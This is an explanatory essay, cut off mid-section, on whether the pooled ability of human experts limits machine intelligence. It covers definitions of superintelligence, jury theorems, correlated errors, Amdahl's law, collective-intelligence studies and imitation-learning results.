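# Is the combined intelligence of human experts a ceiling for machine intelligence?

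## What does the claim say, and what would make a human group a ceiling?

Superintelligence is hypothetical machine intelligence that clearly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ about whether the machine has to exceed one very clever person, a large organisation of experts, or the whole species. One objection to the idea is that a machine can at best combine the abilities of many human experts, and that even a thousand experts combined fall far short of superhuman intelligence. The thousand-expert wording has no known author, although several writers have published arguments that resemble parts of the objection.

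The objection concerns general ability. Machines surpassed people at some individual tasks long ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave calculators and chess programs as examples in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, lies between such narrow machines and a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

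They also define a human collective generously, as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve with members drawn from the entire human population, whether the result comes from the best individual or from a group of the ideal size. We can call this the human pool.

### Two statements in one objection

The thousand-expert objection combines two claims. The first, the shortfall statement, is that the human pool falls far short of superintelligence. The second, the ceiling claim, is that machine intelligence cannot, or in practice will not, go much beyond the human pool.

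Suppose for the moment that ability lies on a single scale. Let H be the level of the human pool, S the level at which superintelligence begins, and M the highest level that machines can reach. The shortfall statement is H < S, and the strict form of the ceiling claim is M ≤ H. Together they imply M < S, so superintelligence never arrives. But H < S alone places no limit on M, so an argument from the shortfall to the ceiling needs another premise that ties machine ability to human ability.

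The same gap appears in simpler cases. An aeroplane can cover a kilometre in ten seconds, but a thousand sprinters running a relay cannot, however they divide the distance, because human legs limit their speed. It is an open question whether the limit on human experts' combined intelligence comes from something that machines share, and adding more experts would not answer it.

Some writers accept that human groups fall short but deny that they are a ceiling for machine intelligence. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. No number of employees could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. The article concludes that AI systems might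 one day think exceptional thoughts at high speed and in great numbers. It starts from nearly the same premise about human groups as the thousand-expert objection but reaches the opposite conclusion about machines.

The physicist example is weaker than it looks, though, because it is a thought experiment that assumes average physicists. The human pool includes its best member, so a pool that contains an Einstein does at least as well as Einstein did. The example supports the narrower point that adding more people does not make up for a lack of exceptional ability when a problem is hard to divide into parts.

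The two statements are also in tension. If the pool falls far short of superintelligence, it must be possible to perform much better than the pool. Someone who defends the ceiling by arguing that nothing could perform much better than a good group of humans must therefore give up the claim that the pool falls far short, at least on the tasks in question.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that today's AI systems are nowhere near matching the general capabilities of humans. Her judgement is about where M stands now, so a person could agree with it and still expect machines to pass the human pool later.

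The single scale is a simplification. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that general intelligence is an ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any single number for it depends on arbitrary weights. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with surprising errors even in its strong domains. If they are right, H and M are each a set of scores, and a machine can beat the human pool on one task and fall below it on another. The ceiling claim then has to be checked task by task. A machine that beats the pool at one task refutes the ceiling for that task but does not settle the claim about general ability.

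### Which humans, and with what tools?

The idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", which compares the machine with a single person. He argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

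That argument has a gap because Good compares the machine with individual people, while large teams design modern computers. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that producing one new chip takes about 400 engineers. A machine could outdo each of those engineers individually without outdoing all 400 working together. Someone who believes the ceiling claim could therefore accept Good's machine and still doubt that it would lead to the runaway improvement he expected.

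In the same 1998 paper, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most capable human minds at nearly everything, from social skills to science and general wisdom. He said companies and the scientific community can do tasks that no individual can, but do not qualify because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one brain in many fields, for example at holding a real-time conversation.

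Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence in general as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he also describes two higher levels. At the first, a machine matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. At the second, which he calls "strong superintelligence", it vastly exceeds that combined capability.

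The book also separates three ways of being superintelligent, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to its third chapter, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it is strongest on work that splits into parallel parts.
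- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

A thousand experts are a gain in collective intelligence, which substitutes poorly for speed. In the guide's example, one person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Much of the shortfall statement's appeal comes from readers picturing speed or quality when they hear "superhuman", then noticing that extra people add little of either. Present-day organisations fall short of Bostrom's standard on the collective measure too, because he reserved the term collective superintelligence for systems much more powerful than any current human group, as AISafety.info notes.

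The largest human group used as a yardstick is the whole species. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who specialises in AI research, suggested that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than "all 8 billion of us" together would certainly count as superintelligence. The same article gives a definition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit petitioning for a halt to superintelligence development: AI that can significantly outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That phrase could mean each human individually or all humans together, and those readings differ as much as Good's yardstick and Tegmark's do.

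Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed standard. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also work at least ten times faster, finishing in about a year or less. Even if the group has only ten thousand people, it puts in 100,000 person-years, compared with 10,000 for a thousand experts over the same decade.

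| Yardstick | Humans on the other side | Where a thousand pooled experts stand |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person | Ahead on work that divides into parts; no better than their best member on work that does not |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains in practically every field | Excluded, because a group is not an intellect |
| Bostrom's "strong superintelligence", 2014 | All of humanity combined | Short by definition |
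| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years, with 2010 technology | Short by definition |
| Tegmark, quoted by CBS News, 2026 | All 8 billion people together | Short by definition |

Under the larger yardsticks, then, the shortfall statement is true by definition. A thousand people are one eight-millionth of humanity, and we need no evidence about intelligence to know that they fall short of something defined as smarter than everyone. Because the statement is true whatever machines turn out to do, we can't learn anything from it about what they will do.

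The choice of standard also affects what the ceiling claim rules out. Under Tegmark's standard or Genewein and colleagues' standard, a ceiling at the human pool rules out superintelligence. Under Good's, it rules out much less, because a machine that matched the human pool on every task would equal the cleverest person everywhere and beat that person wherever pooling helps. Genewein and colleagues also say that a system that only reached human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their full definition. Someone who defends the ceiling claim may therefore be conceding that a machine others would call superintelligent is possible.

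The 2010 date in Genewein and colleagues' standard keeps the human side of the comparison fixed. Human ability depends on tools, textbooks and education, so it would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and letting it do the task. The machine's work would then count as human work, and no machine could ever exceed what humans can do. Bostrom likewise distinguished the direct reach of each form of superintelligence from its indirect reach, since any form could eventually produce the others. Fixing the tools at 2010 and the time at ten years excludes the indirect reach. The group has to solve the problem itself, because Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from that starting point would not be enough to build the machine first.

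They also considered closing the loophole by defining superintelligence as the point where the system alone performs virtually the same as the system together with a large group of humans. They rejected this definition because it may be much harder to meet, and because it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system towards outputs they find worthwhile. They say a benchmark built on the standard they chose would be completely impractical, because it would require very long timescales and an enormous number of human participants. That standard defines superintelligence, but evidence about whether machines have passed the human pool has to come from smaller comparisons.

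### Four routes to a ceiling

The thousand-expert objection leaves out the premise that connects M to H. This premise could take at least four forms. Each would make the ceiling claim true for a different reason, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

**Machines learn only from humans.** A language model starts with imitation learning, in which training adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of human text. This procedure doesn't reward an answer for being better than the human one. If every doctor who contributed to the text made the same mistake, a model that repeated it would score higher than one that corrected it.

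In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, a verifier checks whether the result is good, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The verifier can be the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, a laboratory experiment or a human judge. No human needs to have shown the model the behaviour. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often built from artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have started to match and overtake the initial stage in their use of computing power. "Only from humans" therefore no longer accurately describes how developers train leading models, though this doesn't establish how much the later stages can improve a model.

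Genewein and colleagues describe a more careful version of this route, which does not depend on the word "only". They call it the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Models trained mainly on the products of human thought may be limited to human concepts. They recombine ideas such as force and causality, which people extracted from the world through long observation and testing, but may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. Without calculus or universal gravitation, such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

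That intuition is plausible, but the comparison is unfair. No single person of that era would have succeeded either, and according to the report, humanity took millennia of collective effort to reach its present understanding. A fair test would give the model comparable opportunities to observe, experiment and build on its own results. The report also qualifies the hypothesis by noting that even if the barrier held each AI system near the level of one human, large groups of such systems might still surpass human groups.

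A model that reliably outperforms everyone whose work it learned from would be evidence against a ceiling, while repeated failure to build one despite serious attempts would suggest that a ceiling exists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a sharper test: give a system what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and see whether it produces general relativity. Humans who judge a system's answers can also hold it back, even after they have stopped supplying its examples, because they may be unable to recognise work better than their own.

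**The tasks have no headroom.** Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since two careful players always draw and no intelligence can do better. If most of the tasks people care about were like this, machines would stop near the level of the human pool.

Evidence for this route would compare the best human result with a known or well-estimated optimum. Such optima are often hard to obtain. Genewein and colleagues point out that perfect chess would require searching a game tree too large even for very advanced computers. The gap between strong and perfect play therefore has to be estimated. In other fields, imprecise measurement limits how well anyone can predict the outcome. A task can also leave no room for better answers but plenty for faster ones. A machine that gives the same correct diagnosis as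 a panel of specialists, but in a second rather than a week, has outperformed the panel in Bostrom's speed sense.

**Physics or cost stops progress.** The speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the limits of logic constrain every machine. Genewein and colleagues list these and several other limits, none of which is in dispute. But a limit supports the ceiling claim only if it stops progress near the level of the human pool. The speed of light also limits vehicles, but it is so high that cars could still outrun horses. Useful evidence would show, by calculation or measurement, where a limit lies relative to what human groups already do.

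Cost could impose a ceiling well below any physical limit, which supports the weaker form of the claim, that machines *will not* exceed the pool even though they could. The relevant evidence is the trend in effective compute, a combined measure of hardware and algorithms, which Genewein and colleagues estimate grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down. Their estimate is uncertain, and growth in compute is not the same as growth in ability. If each further step in ability needed vastly more compute than the last, progress could stall for lack of money at almost any level, including the human one. Governments could also stop development, which would create a real ceiling for as long as the policy held, but that ceiling would not be evidence of what machines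 can do.

**Intelligence belongs to societies.** The last route questions whether we should compare single minds at all. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with all the relevant earlier texts. Other people's labour freed his time, and he used mathematics that others had developed. If most human intellectual achievement depends on division of labour and accumulated culture, a lone machine would have to match a whole civilisation, and making it more intelligent might do little to close the gap.

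This is an argument for a ceiling only if machines cannot divide labour or accumulate a culture of their own. If they can, the importance of societies is a reason to build groups of machines. Genewein and colleagues list the formation of AI groups as one of four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence, but they are unsure how far it leads. They write that specialisation in current groups of AI agents is often superficial, and that the gains often come from running work in parallel. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that test whether a group of AI agents outperforms its best member by more than the extra computing power alone would explain, on which kinds of task it does so, and whether many copies of one model can supply the variety that human groups get from having different people.

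## How much more can a thousand experts do than one?

A group of experts can outdo a single expert in two main ways. They can answer the same question separately and combine their answers, so that some of their mistakes cancel out. This helps less when they make the same mistakes. They can also divide a large job and work on its parts at the same time, though this helps less when one step has to wait for another.

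### Combining answers

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the best-known case in 1785. A group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of picking the correct option. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the odds for another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct results settles near p, which is above one half, so the correct votes end up in the majority.

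For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 65% of the time, a group of eleven 75%, and a group of 101 about 98%. With 1,001 voters, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. The effect also runs in reverse. If each of 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

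A thousand moderately good judges are not infallible in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conclusion that they are infallible untenable and faults the assumptions behind it. Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same methods. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove these common causes. Experts in one field probably share more of these causes than a random crowd does, since they have often read the same textbooks and trained in the same methods.

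### How much correlated errors cost

For numerical estimates, a short calculation shows the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective number of experts, n_eff, is the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the group's. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the variance above gives

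n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A thousand experts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 1000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five, independent experts. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a million experts would be worth no more than five independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
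| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same 1/ρ limit for panels of AI judges, so the limit isn't unique to humans.

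The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand experts are equivalent to 91 independent ones. The calculation also leaves out any bias that all the experts share. If they all tend to estimate 10% too high, their average stays 10% too high however many there are.

The effective number is a poorer guide to majority votes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 is worth about ten independent voters, but only in how tightly its share of votes clusters around the average. The outcome depends on whether that share passes one half. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members all copy one common vote with some fixed probability and otherwise vote independently. Suppose that probability is 0.2 and each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of a thousand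 such voters is right 60% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, or about 92% overall. Five independent voters, roughly the effective number for this group, would be right only 68% of the time.

With the same correlation, a large vote can also gain nothing. Suppose the evidence is sound on 60% of questions, where each expert is right 78% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 33% of the time. Each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, and their votes still correlate at about 0.2. But the majority of a thousand experts is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is also right 60% of the time, no better than one expert. The value of a large vote depends on how often most voters are wrong together, which happens on 8% of questions in the copying example and 40% in this one.

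### The best member and the average member

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an identity that shows what averaging guarantees. If xᵢ is each person's estimate, x̄ the average estimate and θ the true value, then

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual's squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and three experts estimate 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The crowd's estimate is their mean, 110, and the squared distances from it average 600, which is the diversity. The crowd's squared error is therefore 700 − 600 = 100.

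Diversity is never negative, so the crowd's squared error can't be larger than the average member's. In this example the crowd only ties its best member, who also said 110. The human pool includes its best member, so beating the average person isn't enough to show that pooling has added anything. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), earlier definitions of crowd wisdom mostly compared a crowd with its average member. The paper also examines when relying on one skilled judge would be better, and reports that when people see each other's predictions, those predictions can become more alike and the group less accurate.

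How much averaging helps varies widely from task to task. In a 1924 experiment recounted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Kate Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. The individual rankings correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average, while the combined ranking reached 0.94. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that professional economic forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had only a moderate advantage as a crowd over its individual members. The crowd's error also tended to be larger when the forecasts were more diverse. This is consistent with Page's identity, which is plain algebra. When something is hard to predict, forecasters may disagree more and also make larger individual errors, and the increase in individual error can outweigh the increase in diversity.

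Voting and averaging also work only when members already have useful answers. A thousand physicists voting on six explanations of an experiment may choose more reliably than one physicist would. But if the right explanation is a seventh that none of them has thought of, they won't find it by voting.

### Dividing the work

The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*. Some tasks are divisible, meaning that different people can do different parts. Others are unitary and have no useful parts to hand out. He also distinguished tasks by how contributions combine:

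- In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the group's output is the sum of what the members do.
- In a disjunctive task, such as a puzzle with one answer, the group uses one member's solution and does as well as its best solver at most.
- In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, the weakest member sets the pace.

Designing an airliner is a largely divisible task. Engineers can work on the wings, the engines and the wiring at the same time, and no single engineer has to understand every component. Choosing a chess move is closer to a unitary, disjunctive task. A thousand players can each suggest a move, but the group can play only one, so it needs at least one good suggestion and a way to recognise it.

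The best member of a group tends to be better when the group is larger, but the improvement slows quickly as the group grows. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of ten randomly chosen people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Going from ten people to a thousand therefore raises the ability of the best member by about 1.7 standard deviations on average.

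This effect makes it harder to interpret the older experiments on group problem-solving, in which groups usually beat individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several of these experiments. If one person solves a puzzle 30% of the time, four people working separately have a 76% chance that at least one solves it, so a group of four can beat the average individual without any benefit from discussion. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 experiment with games like twenty questions, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

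Discussion can still help. In a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw, four-person groups solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and members more often rejected one another's suggestions than their own. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that error correction may be an important part of a group's advantage.

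Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its process loss, which comes from poor coordination or low motivation. Coordination quickly gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500. Organisations reduce the number of pairs who need to talk by creating departments and managers, but information can then get lost between them.

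Even a group with no process loss can't speed up steps that must happen in sequence. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers can share the rest equally, the speed-up over one worker is

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n].

If 10% of a task is sequential, a thousand people finish it about 9.9 times faster than one person, and no number of people can make it more than ten times faster. Suppose a project would take one person ten years, including one year of steps that each depend on the last. A thousand people could finish the other nine years of work in a little over three days, but they would still need a full year for the sequential steps.

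Amdahl's formula can also be written n / [1 + (n − 1)s]. This is the formula for the effective number of experts, with s in place of ρ, so the table above also gives the speed-ups for different sequential shares.

A thousand copies of a machine that thought at human speed would face the same limit. But faster thinking would also shorten the sequential steps. If one worker could do every step ten times faster, the year of sequential work would take about five weeks.

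### Do groups have a general ability of their own?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g, or general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups and called it c.

In one study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played checkers against a computer. One factor, called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores on the earlier tasks, and the next largest accounted for 18%. A group's score on c had a correlation of 0.52 with its performance at checkers. The average and highest intelligence scores of its members had correlations with checkers performance of only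 0.18 and 0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the main factor accounted for 44% of the variation. Across both studies, c correlated weakly with the intelligence of a group's best member (0.19) and somewhat more strongly with the members' average skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have lower scores.

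Other researchers have challenged these results. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with a substantial effect across group tasks. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes that reanalysis and adds two meta-analyses. Across 857 groups, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, half its correlation with checkers performance in the first study. Woolley or her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt they made, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Members' average IQ correlated even more weakly with group performance, at 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had given an average of 0.28.

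The strongest support for c comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the meta-analysis covered only studies that used one test battery from MIT and left out other published work, most of which reached different conclusions. When they tested 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the scores better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, re-examined the 22 studies and now favour a model with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning.

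This dispute has limited bearing on the thousand-expert objection, because the correlations compare groups with one another and don't measure how far a group exceeds its best member. The groups were also tiny. But if collaboration matters as much as Riedl and colleagues found, gathering a thousand brilliant people doesn't guarantee a brilliant group. The human pool, which is well organised by definition, could then be far better than most real groups.

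### Larger groups

The Good Judgment Project is one of the better tests of pooling outside the laboratory. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to teams that could discuss questions online. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that after the first year the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the people working alone. The organisers then put the most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, in elite teams. Those teams beat prediction markets, in which people trade bets on future events, by 15% to 30%. Both teamwork and the selection of accurate forecasters contributed to the elite teams' success.

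Chess is a much harder task to divide. On 21 June 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov began an internet game against a "World Team" that anyone could join. According to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), four young chess stars coached the team by suggesting moves, the public voted for one of these or for a move of their own, and the team played the move with the most votes. Microsoft later counted more than 50,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* reports that he later called the game "the greatest game in the history of chess."

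The World Team clearly played better than its average voter. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, reports that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, and that moves experts considered obviously bad sometimes received up to 10%. He argues that the team played better because it coordinated. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, was one of the coaches, and Richard Bean, in a 1999 account of the game, says she put in far more effort than the other three coaches. So the system gave a large crowd a way to find and follow careful analysis by a few strong players.

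We can't judge how strong the World Team was from one game, and there was no second team without the public vote to compare it with. Kasparov's win shows that having 50,000 people, including some grandmasters, did not guarantee that the team would outplay the best individual. Yet the crowd kept the game close for a long time, which suggests that good organisation can help even in chess, where people can analyse different lines overnight but still have to agree on one move.

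In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to ask whether many people could solve a research problem together in public. The resulting Polymath project looked for a new, more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions, you can't fill any fixed share of it without completing a line. Gowers and Nielsen wrote in *Nature* later that year that 27 people had contributed about 800 comments in 37 days, by which time the core problem was probably solved.

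A later Polymath project shows how individual and group work can alternate. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 70 million apart. A Polymath group improved parts of his argument and reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246. Individuals supplied the two main methods, and the group was very good at improving them. The first project shows that a group can also develop a proof together, though it had 27 contributors, far fewer than a thousand.

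### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Corporations are the largest groups that regularly work on a shared goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that they are superhuman only on work that can be divided well among people. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he points out that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that tried to play Go in 2010 would probably have played little better than its strongest player, and so would have lost to the world champion. He also cites Kasparov's win against the World Team. The Go company is a thought experiment, but in 2017 five professionals consulting one another lost a game to the Go program AlphaGo.

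Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Prediction markets can combine many people's beliefs about events in the near future, but no one knows a similar way to combine their planning skill. Corporations are therefore often worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a corporation is following. He adds that employees have to explain their ideas to each other in words. A machine might use more computing power to run one larger mind, whose parts could exchange information much faster than people can talk.

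By contrast, DRMacIver claims in *How to build a superintelligence* that people have been able to build useful superintelligences for about 100,000 years, because groups can reason and do things far beyond any individual. He says existing groups are often "ad hoc and dumb" because people rarely design them for this purpose. If so, existing companies are poor evidence of what human groups could do. A commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations goes further and suggests that ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, could match a deeper mind, or even a faster one.

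Part of this disagreement is about which standard to use for superintelligence, since a large company outperforms one person at many tasks but not at nearly all of them. The rest is about how many seemingly indivisible tasks we could divide if we organised ourselves better. DRMacIver is right that we haven't tried very hard, and the World Team did better once it had good ways to coordinate. But the suggestion about speed conflicts with Amdahl's law, since people can finish a chain of dependent steps only as fast as they can do each step, however they are organised. Greater depth is harder to rule out, although DRMacIver gives no example of an organisation in which average thinkers together matched an exceptional one.

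### The size of the human pool

Researchers have measured how much pooling adds in settings such as small laboratory groups, forecasting teams and crowds estimating quantities. These results don't combine into a single number, because the gain depends on the task and on whether the group is compared with its average member or its best one. I know of no experiment that compared a thousand well-coordinated experts with the best of them working alone, across the same wide range of difficult problems.

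AI Impacts considers it an open question which tasks large organisations do much better than one person, and whether there are tasks on which organisations can't keep improving.

The correlation between experts' errors is just as uncertain where it matters most, on unsolved research problems. Estimating it requires known answers, which these problems don't yet have. A field's shared mistakes may only become visible after someone corrects them. So the claim that a thousand experts fall *far* short of superintelligence isn't based on a measurement.

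The limits on pooling expertise are better understood, and they come from the group's members and the structure of the task. Adding experts who share a blind spot won't remove it, but adding someone without it might. It is less clear whether a machine that learned from those experts' writing could be free of it.

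## Can a machine that learns from people go beyond the people it learned from?

Imitation learning rewards a language model for matching human text, including its mistakes. The model's training error is lowest when the probability it gives each next word matches how often people write that word. If 30% of people give the same wrong answer to a question, the best imitator also gives that answer 30% of the time.

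Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this argument for a ceiling into a proof. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). An imitator with unlimited data and perfect learning ends up with the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Let R be the average score that someone earns for their answers, for example 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The imitator's score is then the average of the experts' scores:

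R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

A machine that imitates a group of experts behaves like someone who picks one of them at random for each question and repeats what that expert would say. Its expected accuracy is therefore the average of the experts' accuracies, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question and that the imitator draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. If either assumption fails, an imitator can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from.

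### Averaging out errors

Developers can change how a model chooses its answers without retraining it. A setting called temperature, written τ, turns the learned probabilities p(y) into new ones:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ),

where the sum covers all the possible answers y′. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they were. Lower temperatures favour the answers that were already common, and near zero the model always gives the most likely one.

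Suppose half the experts give the right answer to a question and the rest split evenly among five wrong ones, so that each wrong answer has a probability of 10%. An answer drawn at random from this distribution is right 50% of the time, but the most likely answer is always right. If instead 60% of the experts share one mistake and the other 40% are right, the most likely answer is always wrong.

| What the experts answer | Right at temperature 1 | Right at temperature 0.5 | Right near temperature 0 |
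|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right, 10% on each of five mistakes | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% on one shared mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues show that sampling from a model at low temperature amounts to a vote among the experts it learned from, so the result can be wrong when many of them make the same mistake.

A model that gives the experts' most common answer can beat each of them individually, but it only matches them as a group, because they could hold this vote themselves. In the case of the shared mistake, the model does worse than the group could, because a well-organised group might find out that the 40% had better reasons.

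To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games that people had played on the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in written records of the games, without a board or any explanation of the rules. Each model learned only from players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

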